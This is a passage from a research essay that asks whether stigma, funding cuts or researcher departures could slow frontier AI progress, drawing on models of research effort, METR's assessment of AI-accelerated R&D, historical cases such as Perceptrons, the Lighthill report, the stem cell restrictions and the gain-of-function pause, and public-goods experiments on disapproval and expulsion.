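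Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year. If half of that effort disappeared and the rest kept tripling, progress would slow at first, then regain its speed over a few years as the remaining researchers made the easier discoveries their former colleagues had left behind. Efficiency would end up about seven and a half months behind where it would otherwise have been. Even a 99.9 percent loss would cause a delay of only a little over six years. In this model, a sanction that drives people out once causes a limited delay, while one that stops the workforce from growing slows progress for as long as it lasts.

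### Who leaves and who replaces them

Some researchers are more productive than others, so who leaves may matter more than how many leave. Scher and colleagues guessed that a few hundred of the 5,000 are critical. Suppose that 300 people account for half of the progress and the other 4,700 for the rest. If all 300 left, the companies would lose only 6 percent of their staff, but with p = 0.5 progress would slow by 29 percent. If 500 of the others left instead, progress would slow by less than 3 percent.

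Social disapproval may not sway the most productive researchers first, because they have the most interesting work and the highest pay to give up. But they also have the most freedom to go elsewhere, and a handful of resignations among them could slow progress more than a large petition from junior staff.

Companies will also try to replace the researchers who leave. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 leave, and companies fill 800 of the vacancies with people who are 70 percent as productive. This reduces the loss from 20 percent of the workforce to the equivalent of 8.8 percent. With p = 0.5, progress slows by 4.5 percent instead of 10.6 percent.

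Researchers have been easy to replace so far, judging by how fast the companies have grown. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier companies doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. These figures include salespeople and lawyers, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate. But if it also doubled each year, a company that lost half its researchers would have as many as before in a year.

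The same growth makes a company dependent on recruits. When staff double every year, half of those there at the end of the year are new. Stigma could therefore slow progress more by deterring newcomers than by driving out established researchers, even though resignations attract more attention. If recruitment fell so that the workforce grew by 50 percent a year instead of doubling, after two years the company would have 56 percent of the researchers it would otherwise have had. With p = 0.5, it would be working at 75 percent of the speed it would otherwise have reached.

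Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. This should make researchers who leave harder to replace. Companies might also have to pay more to fill jobs that people are ashamed of. Yet the frontier companies expanded quickly during the years when fewer researchers were arriving, so they evidently found people anyway.

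### Experiments need chips as well as people

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other work. If a researcher leaves, her colleagues can use her share of the computing power to run more experiments of their own.

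Spending gives a rough idea of how much each input matters. In economics, if a company divides its budget efficiently, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage change in output from a 1 percent change in that input. Cunningham and colleagues apply this result, citing an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If progress is proportional to research effort, this suggests that p is about 0.33. Losing half the researchers would then leave 79 percent of the speed and stretch the halving time to ten months. But the result is reliable only for small changes, and it could badly understate the effect of losing half.

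If many researchers left, the size of the slowdown would depend partly on whether chips can replace people. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) got opposite answers from two models. In its baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so a company that lost researchers could make up for it by buying more chips. In the other, which accounts for frontier experiments needing ever more compute, they are strong complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

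If researchers and compute are complements, the effect of departures depends on which is scarce. A company with 1,000 researchers but only enough chips to keep 800 busy could lose 200 of them without slowing down. After that, every resignation would leave chips idle, and progress would fall in proportion to the number of researchers left, as with p = 1. Both researchers who wrote the 2025 study also worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls its findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies could learn more by giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute, though this would be expensive.

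Other evidence suggests that chips are an important limit. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* says that some of these improvements might even look harmful in a small experiment, and concludes that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

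A limit on chips might therefore slow the discovery of new methods more than a large exodus of researchers would. It would also make sanctions on researchers less necessary, although the argument for sanctions began with the fear that better algorithms would undermine such a limit. The two measures could still be complementary. A researcher who leaves a frontier company for a small laboratory loses access to the experiments needed to find out which ideas work at scale, but takes along what the company has already learned. Epoch AI points out that when most of the spending goes to exploration, a competitor who knows what worked can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

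### Where the work is done

Grant committees, journals and conference organisers have more power over academics than over company researchers, but few leading models now come from universities. Companies produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to a United Nations University summary of Stanford's index. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as training code and dataset sizes for some of their largest systems, according to the same summary. Journals can't reject research that companies don't submit, and outsiders may not know about a discovery or whom to shun for it.

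Suppose universities do 10 percent of the research that advances AI methods, and sanctions drive out half of the academics doing it. The field loses 5 percent of its researchers. With p = 0.5, progress slows by 2.5 percent and the halving time goes from eight months to about eight months and six days. Removing every academic would add less than two weeks to the original halving time.

The figure for notable models probably understates what universities contribute, because it counts who builds large systems. Building them takes money, but an academic can publish a useful method without doing so. Universities also train the people companies hire. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) records a 22 percent rise in new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada between 2022 and 2024. It also finds that the new PhDs took jobs in academia rather than industry, reversing the earlier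 pattern.

That reversal means academic sanctions would affect more people, but those people have already chosen not to join the companies. Making universities less welcoming could push some of them towards the companies, where they would have far more compute. If the aim is to slow frontier progress, discouraging students from taking company jobs would be better than cutting their professors' grants. Targeting the companies' investors and employees would be better still.

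### When AI does part of the research

The model so far includes only people, but AI systems now do a good deal of the work. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

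METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Since October 2025, scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), though METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

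In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Lorica also notes that the speed-up falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models, and that tasks with clear answers may be a poor guide to messier work. METR measured models' abilities, not the compute needed to reach a given score, so its figures can't simply replace the eight-month halving time.

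They do show how much harder it has become to slow progress through a sanction. Suppose people and AI assistance multiply each other, so that losing researchers still reduces speed by the percentages in the table. Anthropic is now going twice as fast as it was in 2025. To bring it back to that pace, half of its researchers would have to leave if p is 1, and three quarters if p is 0.5. Fewer departures would still make the company slower than it would otherwise be, but it would remain faster than it was in 2025.

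There is less evidence from other companies. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a study of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which found that its contributors completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in mid-2026, up from about 2 percent a year earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

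People could still be the bottleneck if AI can't do some parts of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do. As AI improves, each chip does more work and the human share shrinks. If the tasks only people can do take up a fifth of a researcher's time, and AI does the rest almost instantly, a company could keep up its old pace with a fifth of its staff. If it kept everyone, it could go up to five times as fast, and the people doing the remaining tasks would be extremely valuable.

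One such task may be judging which experiments are worth running, and AI is improving at that too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared research decisions made by AI and by human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

If AI becomes good enough at research, progress could speed up without more researchers or compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on an index of AI ability made research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on this index. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That works out at 9 percent a point, and is very likely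 an overestimate. AI had therefore apparently not reached the threshold by September, when the paper appeared, though Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising.

METR's assessment two months later makes the threshold look closer. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Anthropic also redacted most of the other evidence METR thought most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check whether people or chips now limit the company's research, which they would most need to know to predict the effect of a sanction.

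Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, meaning that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

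Sanctioning researchers would slow progress most while AI development still depends heavily on them, and that period may be short. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, less than a year away. In 2023, Miller expected job losses to provoke a backlash within 5 to 20 years. Even if the extrapolation is off by several years, a stigma that took a decade to form could come after AI had taken over most of the work it was meant to discourage.

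## What happens to a field when its funding is cut?

Funding can be cut faster than a stigma can form, since a stigma may take a decade and a funder can stop paying as soon as a grant runs out. AI researchers have lost funding before. In the 1960s American funders lost interest in neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, and in the 1970s British funders lost confidence in much of AI. Since then the US government has restricted money for research on embryonic stem cells and for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. How long each field suffered depended largely on whether someone else would fund it.

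### What *Perceptrons* proved

In 1958 the US Office of Naval Research (ONR) announced that it was funding the perceptron, an early neural network. Frank Rosenblatt had invented it at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. A neural network is a system of simple units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. The first full machine had 400 inputs in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 units that each received signals from part of the grid, and eight outputs. Only the connections between the 512 units and the outputs could learn. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of those connections could perform a task, the machine would find one after a finite number of corrections. The *New York Times* reported that the navy expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence.

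Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT who had been at school with Rosenblatt, thought this line of work was getting money it didn't deserve. He and his colleague Seymour Papert spent years working out what a perceptron couldn't do, and published the results as *Perceptrons* in 1969. One of their problems was parity, which means telling whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even. With only two points, the question is whether exactly one of them is lit. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for a lit point and 0 for a dark one. A single unit multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, and answers yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ. To be right every time, it needs:

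- w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, to answer yes when only one point is lit
- 0 ≤ θ, to answer no when both are dark
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, to answer no when both are lit

But if both weights are greater than θ, and θ isn't negative, their sum must also be greater than θ, so no choice of weights works. An extra unit that responds only when both points are lit can solve the problem by cancelling their signals.

Minsky and Papert proved that, for larger images, at least one of the perceptron's middle units would have to take input from every point. They found a similar difficulty with telling whether a figure is in one piece. The perceptron was supposed to combine many small, local observations, so a unit that needed the whole image defeated the purpose.

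These proofs applied to machines with one layer of adjustable connections. The book offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for machines with several layers. Researchers then knew of no reliable way to train such machines, but they hadn't proved that it was impossible.

### How the book was used

After going back to the original arguments, Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, disagreed with the usual history, in which Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks were a dead end and researchers sensibly gave up. Olazaran attributes this official version to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programmers give a computer explicit rules for handling symbols. Symbolic AI had its own funding and leading figures by then, and it gained legitimacy from the view that neural networks had failed.

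The timing supports him. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), an earlier thesis that draws on interviews with both sides, found that the field was already in crisis by the mid-1960s. In 1962, Rosenblatt published a list of the perceptron's unsolved problems. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried repeatedly to train networks with several layers, failed, and moved on to other engineering problems. A third group, at the Stanford Research Institute, gave up as its money ran out. It hired one of Minsky's students to teach it symbolic programming, then spent up to two years persuading ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to pay for a robot.

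Rosenblatt kept working, but he had trouble raising money well before the book appeared. Marvin Denicoff of the ONR told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 when ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions, and that Rosenblatt never got money on ARPA's scale. A Cornell colleague, however, remembered grants worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and blamed their loss on the Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the military budget for 1970 that required research to have direct military relevance. Congress wasn't targeting perceptrons, but the effect on Rosenblatt was the same as if it had been. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

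The book therefore didn't cause the first cuts, though Papert acknowledged that he and Minsky wrote it partly to stop money and effort going into work they considered misleading. Minsky had been making his case at conferences since the late 1950s. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block answered them in 1970. He pointed out that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a machine that imitates human perception needn't be able to either. He also said that perceptron researchers had only ever regarded the single-layer machine as a first step. These were good answers, but two of the three main American groups had already left the field.

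Papert later wrote that AI researchers had appropriated the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad". In *One AI or Many?*, on The Daily Papert, he describes the standard history as a romantic story that gives him a role.

### Who carried on

A few people worked on neural networks through the 1970s, including Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. Olazaran found that most of this research had moved from AI into neuroscience and psychology, where symbolic AI researchers presumably had less say over grants and jobs. The research was also relatively stronger in Europe than in America.

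Engineers outside the field successfully used Widrow's method for adjusting connections to cancel echoes on telephone lines and to send more data through modems. A funder who wanted to suppress the underlying mathematics would have had to recognise it in applications like these.

In 1979 Hinton and Anderson held a small meeting in La Jolla, California, for people who had unknowingly been doing similar work. Some of them later formed a research group, which in 1986 published two influential volumes on neural networks. These popularised back-propagation, a way to train networks with several layers, which showed that Minsky and Papert had guessed wrong about such networks. Back-propagation measures the error in the output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed.

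### Money or computers?

Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* and the 1986 volumes. Lack of funding was one reason for the gap, but the missing training method and weak computers also held the field back.

Paul Werbos described a form of back-propagation in his 1974 Harvard thesis, but hardly anyone took it up for twelve years. A larger and more respected field would probably have noticed sooner, since its researchers had been looking for such a method. But money didn't guarantee that anyone would find one. Widrow's group had searched without success when interest in the field was at its height, and Denicoff was sceptical of researchers who said that one more year or one more million dollars would have been enough.

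Neural networks needed much better computers to produce practical results. Olazaran quotes a 1987 estimate that the cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years. At that rate, a dollar bought about 2,500 times as much computing in 1986 as in 1969 (10^(17/5) ≈ 2,500). Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the ONR, thought that a large machine would have been pointless in the 1960s even if someone had paid for it. A commenter in *The perceptron controversy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that neural networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. After funding returned in the late 1980s, neural networks still took until the 2010s to overtake other methods, when researchers had powerful graphics chips and far more data.

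The loss of money and standing may therefore have delayed an important idea by up to a decade, but it probably delayed useful products by much less. The effects of lost funding and limited computing power are hard to separate completely, because computers cost money. Olazaran says that symbolic AI researchers at a few ARPA-funded universities monopolised access to computers in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

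### Britain loses confidence in AI

Neural networks fared better in Britain, where the criticism was aimed at other parts of AI. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, wanted help deciding which requests for AI money to grant, according to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, who spent two months reading and talking to researchers.

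The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) includes replies by other scientists. Lighthill found respectable progress in advanced automation and in computer models of the brain, which included neural networks, although progress had often fallen short of expectations. He was much harsher about robots that imitated human abilities without doing useful work. Their builders claimed to be linking automation with brain research, but he saw little evidence that they had. Britain's most damaging review of AI therefore spared neural networks, which American AI researchers had rejected. The robot projects it condemned were the kind that had replaced neural network research at the Stanford Research Institute.

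Lighthill was less independent than he seemed. He believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, and *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council also steered him before he started. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls this quite a strong steer about what he should find. The council was worried about costs, and the report gave it a respectable reason to spend less.

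An overview published with Lighthill and colleagues' report says the report provoked a massive loss of confidence in AI, lasting almost a decade. Research continued, but Britain had no major new programme until after a review in September 1982. By then Japan had announced a ten-year, $850 million computer project with a strong emphasis on AI, and Olazaran describes the British programme that followed as a reaction to the Japanese project. Funding returned without anyone having to refute Lighthill, because the government became more worried about falling behind than about wasting money. The same could easily happen again if one country tried to defund AI while China kept spending.

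### The American stem cell restrictions

Histories like these can't show what would have happened without the cuts, but a study of stem cell research comes closer. Embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any cell in the body, but obtaining them destroys a human embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on existing colonies of these cells, known as cell lines, but not on new ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* puts the number of eligible lines at 21. Private donors and state governments could fund research on any line, although a laboratory that also received federal money had to keep ineligible work physically separate from federally funded work.

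Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, compared embryonic stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American researchers had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998 that scientists considered similarly important, but Bush's policy applied only to stem cells. They counted later papers that cited the founding work in each field, 16 articles on embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. They then used these counts to estimate how much further American stem cell research had fallen behind foreign research than the pattern in RNA interference would predict.

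| Period | American output compared with what the study expected |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

In their summary, Furman and colleagues put the shortfall at 35 to 40 percent, most of it in the first three years. They found that the difference was no longer detectable by 2007.

The policy can't explain the decline in 2001, because Bush announced his decision in August and a paper usually takes six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged researchers. This looks like a chilling effect that began before any restriction.

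The recovery was uneven. Output at the top 25 American universities fell by about 33 percent on average and then recovered almost completely, while output at other institutions fell by 46 percent and recovered only in part. Rich universities could turn to donors. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donations by 2006. Working with foreign scientists also helped. The number of papers by American and foreign scientists together fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while the number of purely American papers fell much more.

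The national recovery started before any state had handed out research grants. New Jersey was the first to do so, in December 2005. In 2004, California committed $3 billion over ten years, and *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* estimates that the state produced 20 percent more stem cell papers than it would have without that commitment.

The American shortfall may overstate the loss to science as a whole. Suppose that American and foreign laboratories would each have published 100 papers, but the policy moved 20 of the American ones abroad. American laboratories would then publish 80 papers and foreign ones 120, so American output would be a third lower than foreign output even though the world total was still 200. Furman and colleagues found no statistically significant change in worldwide stem cell output relative to RNA interference. Displacement is therefore a plausible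 explanation for much of the American shortfall, though the finding doesn't prove that all the missing work moved abroad.

Some researchers may also have stayed put and switched to animal or adult stem cells, which were still eligible for federal money. Many laboratories already used several kinds of stem cells. An AI researcher who lost a grant for one training method could similarly switch to another, which might turn out to be just as useful.

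### The pause on virus experiments

The gain-of-function research that worries people most gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading between mammals through the air. It also asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. Agencies could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

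Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said in 2017 that the pause had initially stopped 21 projects. The NIH later let ten of them resume, five on influenza and five on MERS. The remaining eleven were few compared with a whole field such as stem cell research, but they were the experiments the government was most worried about. The pause also affected scientists abroad who received American funding, including Ron Fouchier, who ran an influenza laboratory in Rotterdam.

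The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review, in which a panel weighed the risks and benefits of such projects before they were funded. By 2019 the government had approved influenza work by Fouchier and by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. So the pause delayed some of the field's best-known work by several years but did not end it.

A broader review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to replace it within 120 days. His order stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended funding for such research in the United States until the new policy was ready. In July the NIH told researchers to suspend dozens of projects. The new policy was not ready by the September 2025 deadline, so the suspension lasted longer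 than the original four months.

Trump's order also went further than the 2014 pause. An institution that broke the rules could lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. This gives the government some control over work it doesn't fund, because few universities would risk all their life-science grants for one experiment.

### Why some cuts lasted longer

| Case | Dependence on one funder | Substitutes | How long the effect lasted |
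|---|---|---|---|
| American neural networks | Very high; the ONR was probably Rosenblatt's only major backer | Small grants in neuroscience and psychology; work abroad | About 15 to 20 years |
| British AI | High | Few for basic research; industry for some automation | Almost a decade |
| American stem cell research | Moderate | Donors, states and foreign partners | About six years, less at top universities |
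| Gain-of-function research | High | Few; the work needs secure laboratories and has little commercial value | Three years or more for most projects without an exemption |

Dependence on one funder explains only part of the differences. The virus researchers depended heavily on the government but got back to work sooner than the neural network researchers, because their pause was temporary and officials had promised to review it. Neural network research lost funding without an announced pause, because funders had come to believe the work was a waste of money, and they had no set date to reconsider.

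A cut is also likely to last longer if people in the field support it. Most stem cell researchers thought the restrictions were wrong and looked for ways round them, with help from universities and donors. Perceptron researchers had far fewer allies, because many AI researchers agreed with Minsky. A cut is much harder to organise when most people in the field find the work exciting.

### What could a funder withhold from AI now?

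AI is in a much stronger position than any of these fields was. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a large public funder of American computer science, has been spending a little over $700 million a year on AI. OpenAI spent about seven times as much on computing power for research and development in 2024. Companies build nearly all the leading models, so most frontier research would continue if the NSF stopped funding AI. A company could also easily rescue a promising university group, perhaps by hiring its members.

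The recent cuts to American science show how little frontier AI depends on public funding. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than a thousand NSF grants and proposed to cut the agency's budget by more than half, while protecting AI as a priority. Congress rejected most of that reduction in January 2026. The NSF also offered only 1,000 new graduate fellowships in its first round in 2025, about half the usual number, and added 500 later. Even when AI is exempt, such cuts can reduce the supply of mathematicians, statisticians and engineers for AI companies to hire, though this takes years to matter.

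Private investors have more to withhold. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have needed enormous sums from outside to buy chips and train models, and a new competitor would need even more help. But if one investor refuses on principle, another can take their place. The stem cell case shows how well a few rich donors can fill a gap, and AI investors have a profit motive that the donors to Harvard lacked. Google and Meta can pay for much of their research out of advertising revenue, so a boycott by outside investors would do more damage to their smaller rivals. A boycott would be much more likely to work if investors were already losing faith in the returns, as ARPA and the ONR had with perceptrons.

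Computing power is harder to replace than money. The stem cell policy restricted materials, and researchers without approved cells had to find both new funding and a separate laboratory. A government that pays for academic computing could similarly forbid researchers from using it to study more efficient training. It could also copy Trump's virus order and cut off all science grants to a university that did such work with private money. This would affect academic researchers who depend on public grants for other things, but not a company that owns a data centre.

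Public funders probably have the most influence over approaches that companies haven't yet adopted. A new method may need years of support before it attracts investors, and funders can decline to provide it, as some have with mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). But mirror life is a recognisable goal that would require long and expensive laboratory work. The next important training method might look like an unpromising idea in statistics or neuroscience, and cost very little until someone tries it at scale. In the 1970s, a few people continued neural network research through that kind of work while most of AI's funders had lost interest.

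## How do researchers react to disapproval and exclusion?

The few researchers who kept working on neural networks in the 1970s put up with low standing and small grants. Most of the field had moved on, and it is hard to tell how many left because colleagues disapproved and how many because the money ran out. Economists have separated the two effects in laboratory games, where they can add disapproval without changing anything else.

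### Disapproval and expulsion in the laboratory

Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, put students in Indiana and Lyon into groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 units of money and chose how much to put into a shared pot. Each unit in the pot paid 0.4 units to every member of the group. If everyone gave everything, each player would finish the round with 32 units, compared with 20 if no one gave anything. But whatever the others did, a player earned most by giving nothing, because each unit given cost the giver a net 0.6 units.

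For the first ten rounds, players could not sanction those who gave little. For the next ten, they could send each other up to ten points of disapproval, which cost nothing to send and took no money from the recipient. Average giving rose from 6.55 units to 8.97. In other groups, the points worked as fines, and giving rose from 6.03 to 11.14. Disapproval raised giving about as much as fines did at first, but less in later rounds. Once the sanctions ended, giving fell in all 23 groups.

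The effect of disapproval depended on people meeting again. When the computer reshuffled the groups every round, players gave only 4.97 units on average despite the disapproval points. The effect also depended on critics agreeing, because players tended to give more in the next round only if they had received more than 15 of the 30 points the others could send, and no single critic could send more than ten. When points carried fines, one point was enough to raise giving. An AI researcher whom strangers condemn online and colleagues admire is therefore in a fairly comfortable position, since she need not deal with the strangers again.

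Expulsion is a stronger threat. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005), 128 students at Brown University played a similar game in groups of 16. Without sanctions, they gave 67 percent of their money in the first round and 8 percent in the fifteenth and last. They then played again under a rule that let half the group vote a member out into a poorer group for the rest of the game. This time they gave 83 percent in the first round and about 98 percent by the twelfth.

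These groups expelled an average of 4.5 members out of 16, and students with more practice at this version expelled only 1.25. The threat of exclusion was powerful. Most low givers who received a few votes took them as a warning and gave more, but giving collapsed in the last round, when no vote could follow. Groups could no longer influence the players they had expelled, most of whom soon gave nothing because their new groups were too small for giving to pay.

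Sanctions can also provoke revenge. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-player game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, and let them pay one unit to take three from someone else. In some cities, players fined people who had matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as people who had given less. Players who had just been fined were especially likely to do this. The power to fine raised giving in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. With fines available, students in Boston gave an average of 18 units out of 20, while students in Athens gave 5.7. Fining the generous was more common in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

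In all three experiments it was obvious who was helping the group, but AI researchers and their critics disagree about who is helping. A researcher who expects AI to cure diseases thinks that she is contributing to the common good and that her critics are detracting from it, so she may feel entitled to retaliate.

Researchers also have more to lose by complying than the players in these games did. The Brown students earned about $25 for the whole session, while a researcher who gives up capabilities research may lose most of her income and the skills she spent a decade acquiring. Exclusion is different too, because players voted out of a group received half their previous allowance, whereas a researcher shunned by universities can join a company that offers higher pay and more chips. The experiments are good evidence that people dislike disapproval, but only weak evidence of how much they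 will give up to avoid it.

### When politicians attacked scientists' grants

*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) studied scientists whose careers were at stake. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The proposal failed by two votes. A congressional aide later sent the NIH a list of 157 researchers, most of whom worked on sexual behaviour or drug use. Republicans said the aide had sent it by accident, and a conservative Christian lobby group claimed to have written it. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant on the list, so the researchers were publicly condemned but lost no funding.

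Kempner interviewed 30 of them and sent a survey to all 162 people whom the politicians or the list had named. Eighty-two replied.

| Reaction to the controversy | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed provocative words from later grant applications | 51% |
| Became more likely to seek money outside the NIH | 25% |
| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% |
| Redesigned studies to make them less sensitive | 7% |
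| Changed jobs or left the country | 5% |
| Became more committed to the research | About 10% |

Researchers most often reacted by disguising their work. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". NIH officials often recommended such changes. AI researchers could easily do the same, because those trying to halve the compute needed for training can truthfully describe their project as research on saving energy. Critics who choose whom to shun by reading titles and abstracts would miss it.

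Still, 17 percent is a large share of researchers to abandon a study when nobody had lost any money. If the same share of AI researchers stopped looking for better training methods and nobody replaced them, progress would slow by about 9 percent in the simple model with p = 0.5. But most of Kempner's researchers gave up a topic and stayed in the field. Only four changed careers. Two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research.

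Almost half of the respondents felt some pride at being on the list, usually mixed with anxiety and anger, and several called it a "badge of honor". Even those who became more determined censored themselves in some ways. Kempner found no obvious difference in tenure, seniority, expertise, gender or discipline between people who grew cautious and people who grew bolder, though a difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 82.

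The survey had no comparison group, and half of the people named didn't answer. The respondents also depended heavily on the NIH. All but eight had already applied to it again, because they thought only the federal government would pay for projects as large as theirs. Employees of a frontier AI company don't have to word their plans to please a hostile Congress, and their managers may welcome the work that critics object to.

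### Do colleagues really shun people?

Retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, are one test of how scientists treat a disgraced peer. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger, 2017) compared scientists who had suffered a retraction with similar scientists who hadn't. After a retraction, citations to a scientist's earlier papers fell by about 10 percent relative to the comparison group's. When the cause was fraud or misconduct, eminent scientists lost more than obscure ones, but eminence made no difference after an honest mistake.

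Critics of AI would want a penalty that falls hardest on top researchers, because a few hundred people may matter most to progress. But fraud gives colleagues a practical reason to avoid a scientist's other papers, which may also be false. That reason doesn't apply to someone who discovers a dangerous training method. She has shown that her results are worth reading, and rivals who want to keep up have to read them.

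Collaborators seem to be more forgiving than readers. *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network* (Sharma and Mukherjee, 2023) examined 5,972 retracted papers with 24,209 authors and found that the networks of authors involved in retractions changed little over the years compared with those of their "innocent coauthors", who never had a retraction. This comparison would miss the damage if the scandal hurt both groups equally. However, *Costly Collaborations* (2014), which compared co-authors' papers before and after a retraction, also found no change in how many people, institutions or countries they worked with on each paper. These per-paper averages leave out anyone who stopped publishing, so they may miss the people who were shunned most.

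According to *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, surveys in the United States, Britain and Canada found that 9 to 25 percent of academics, and 43 percent of PhD students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who report controversial findings. These answers may overstate what people would do when their own work is at stake, because supporting a campaign against a stranger requires almost no sacrifice, whereas dropping a talented co-author could mean losing a paper.

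### What stigma costs an employer

If people dislike doing work that others condemn, an employer can pay them to put up with it. In *What price the moral high ground?*, the economist Robert Frank imagines two jobs that differ only in their effect on other people, one writing advertisements for a product that causes serious health problems and the other writing them for a charity. At equal pay, the charity would have too many applicants and the other employer too few. The harmful job therefore has to pay more, and the difference in pay measures how much people dislike it.

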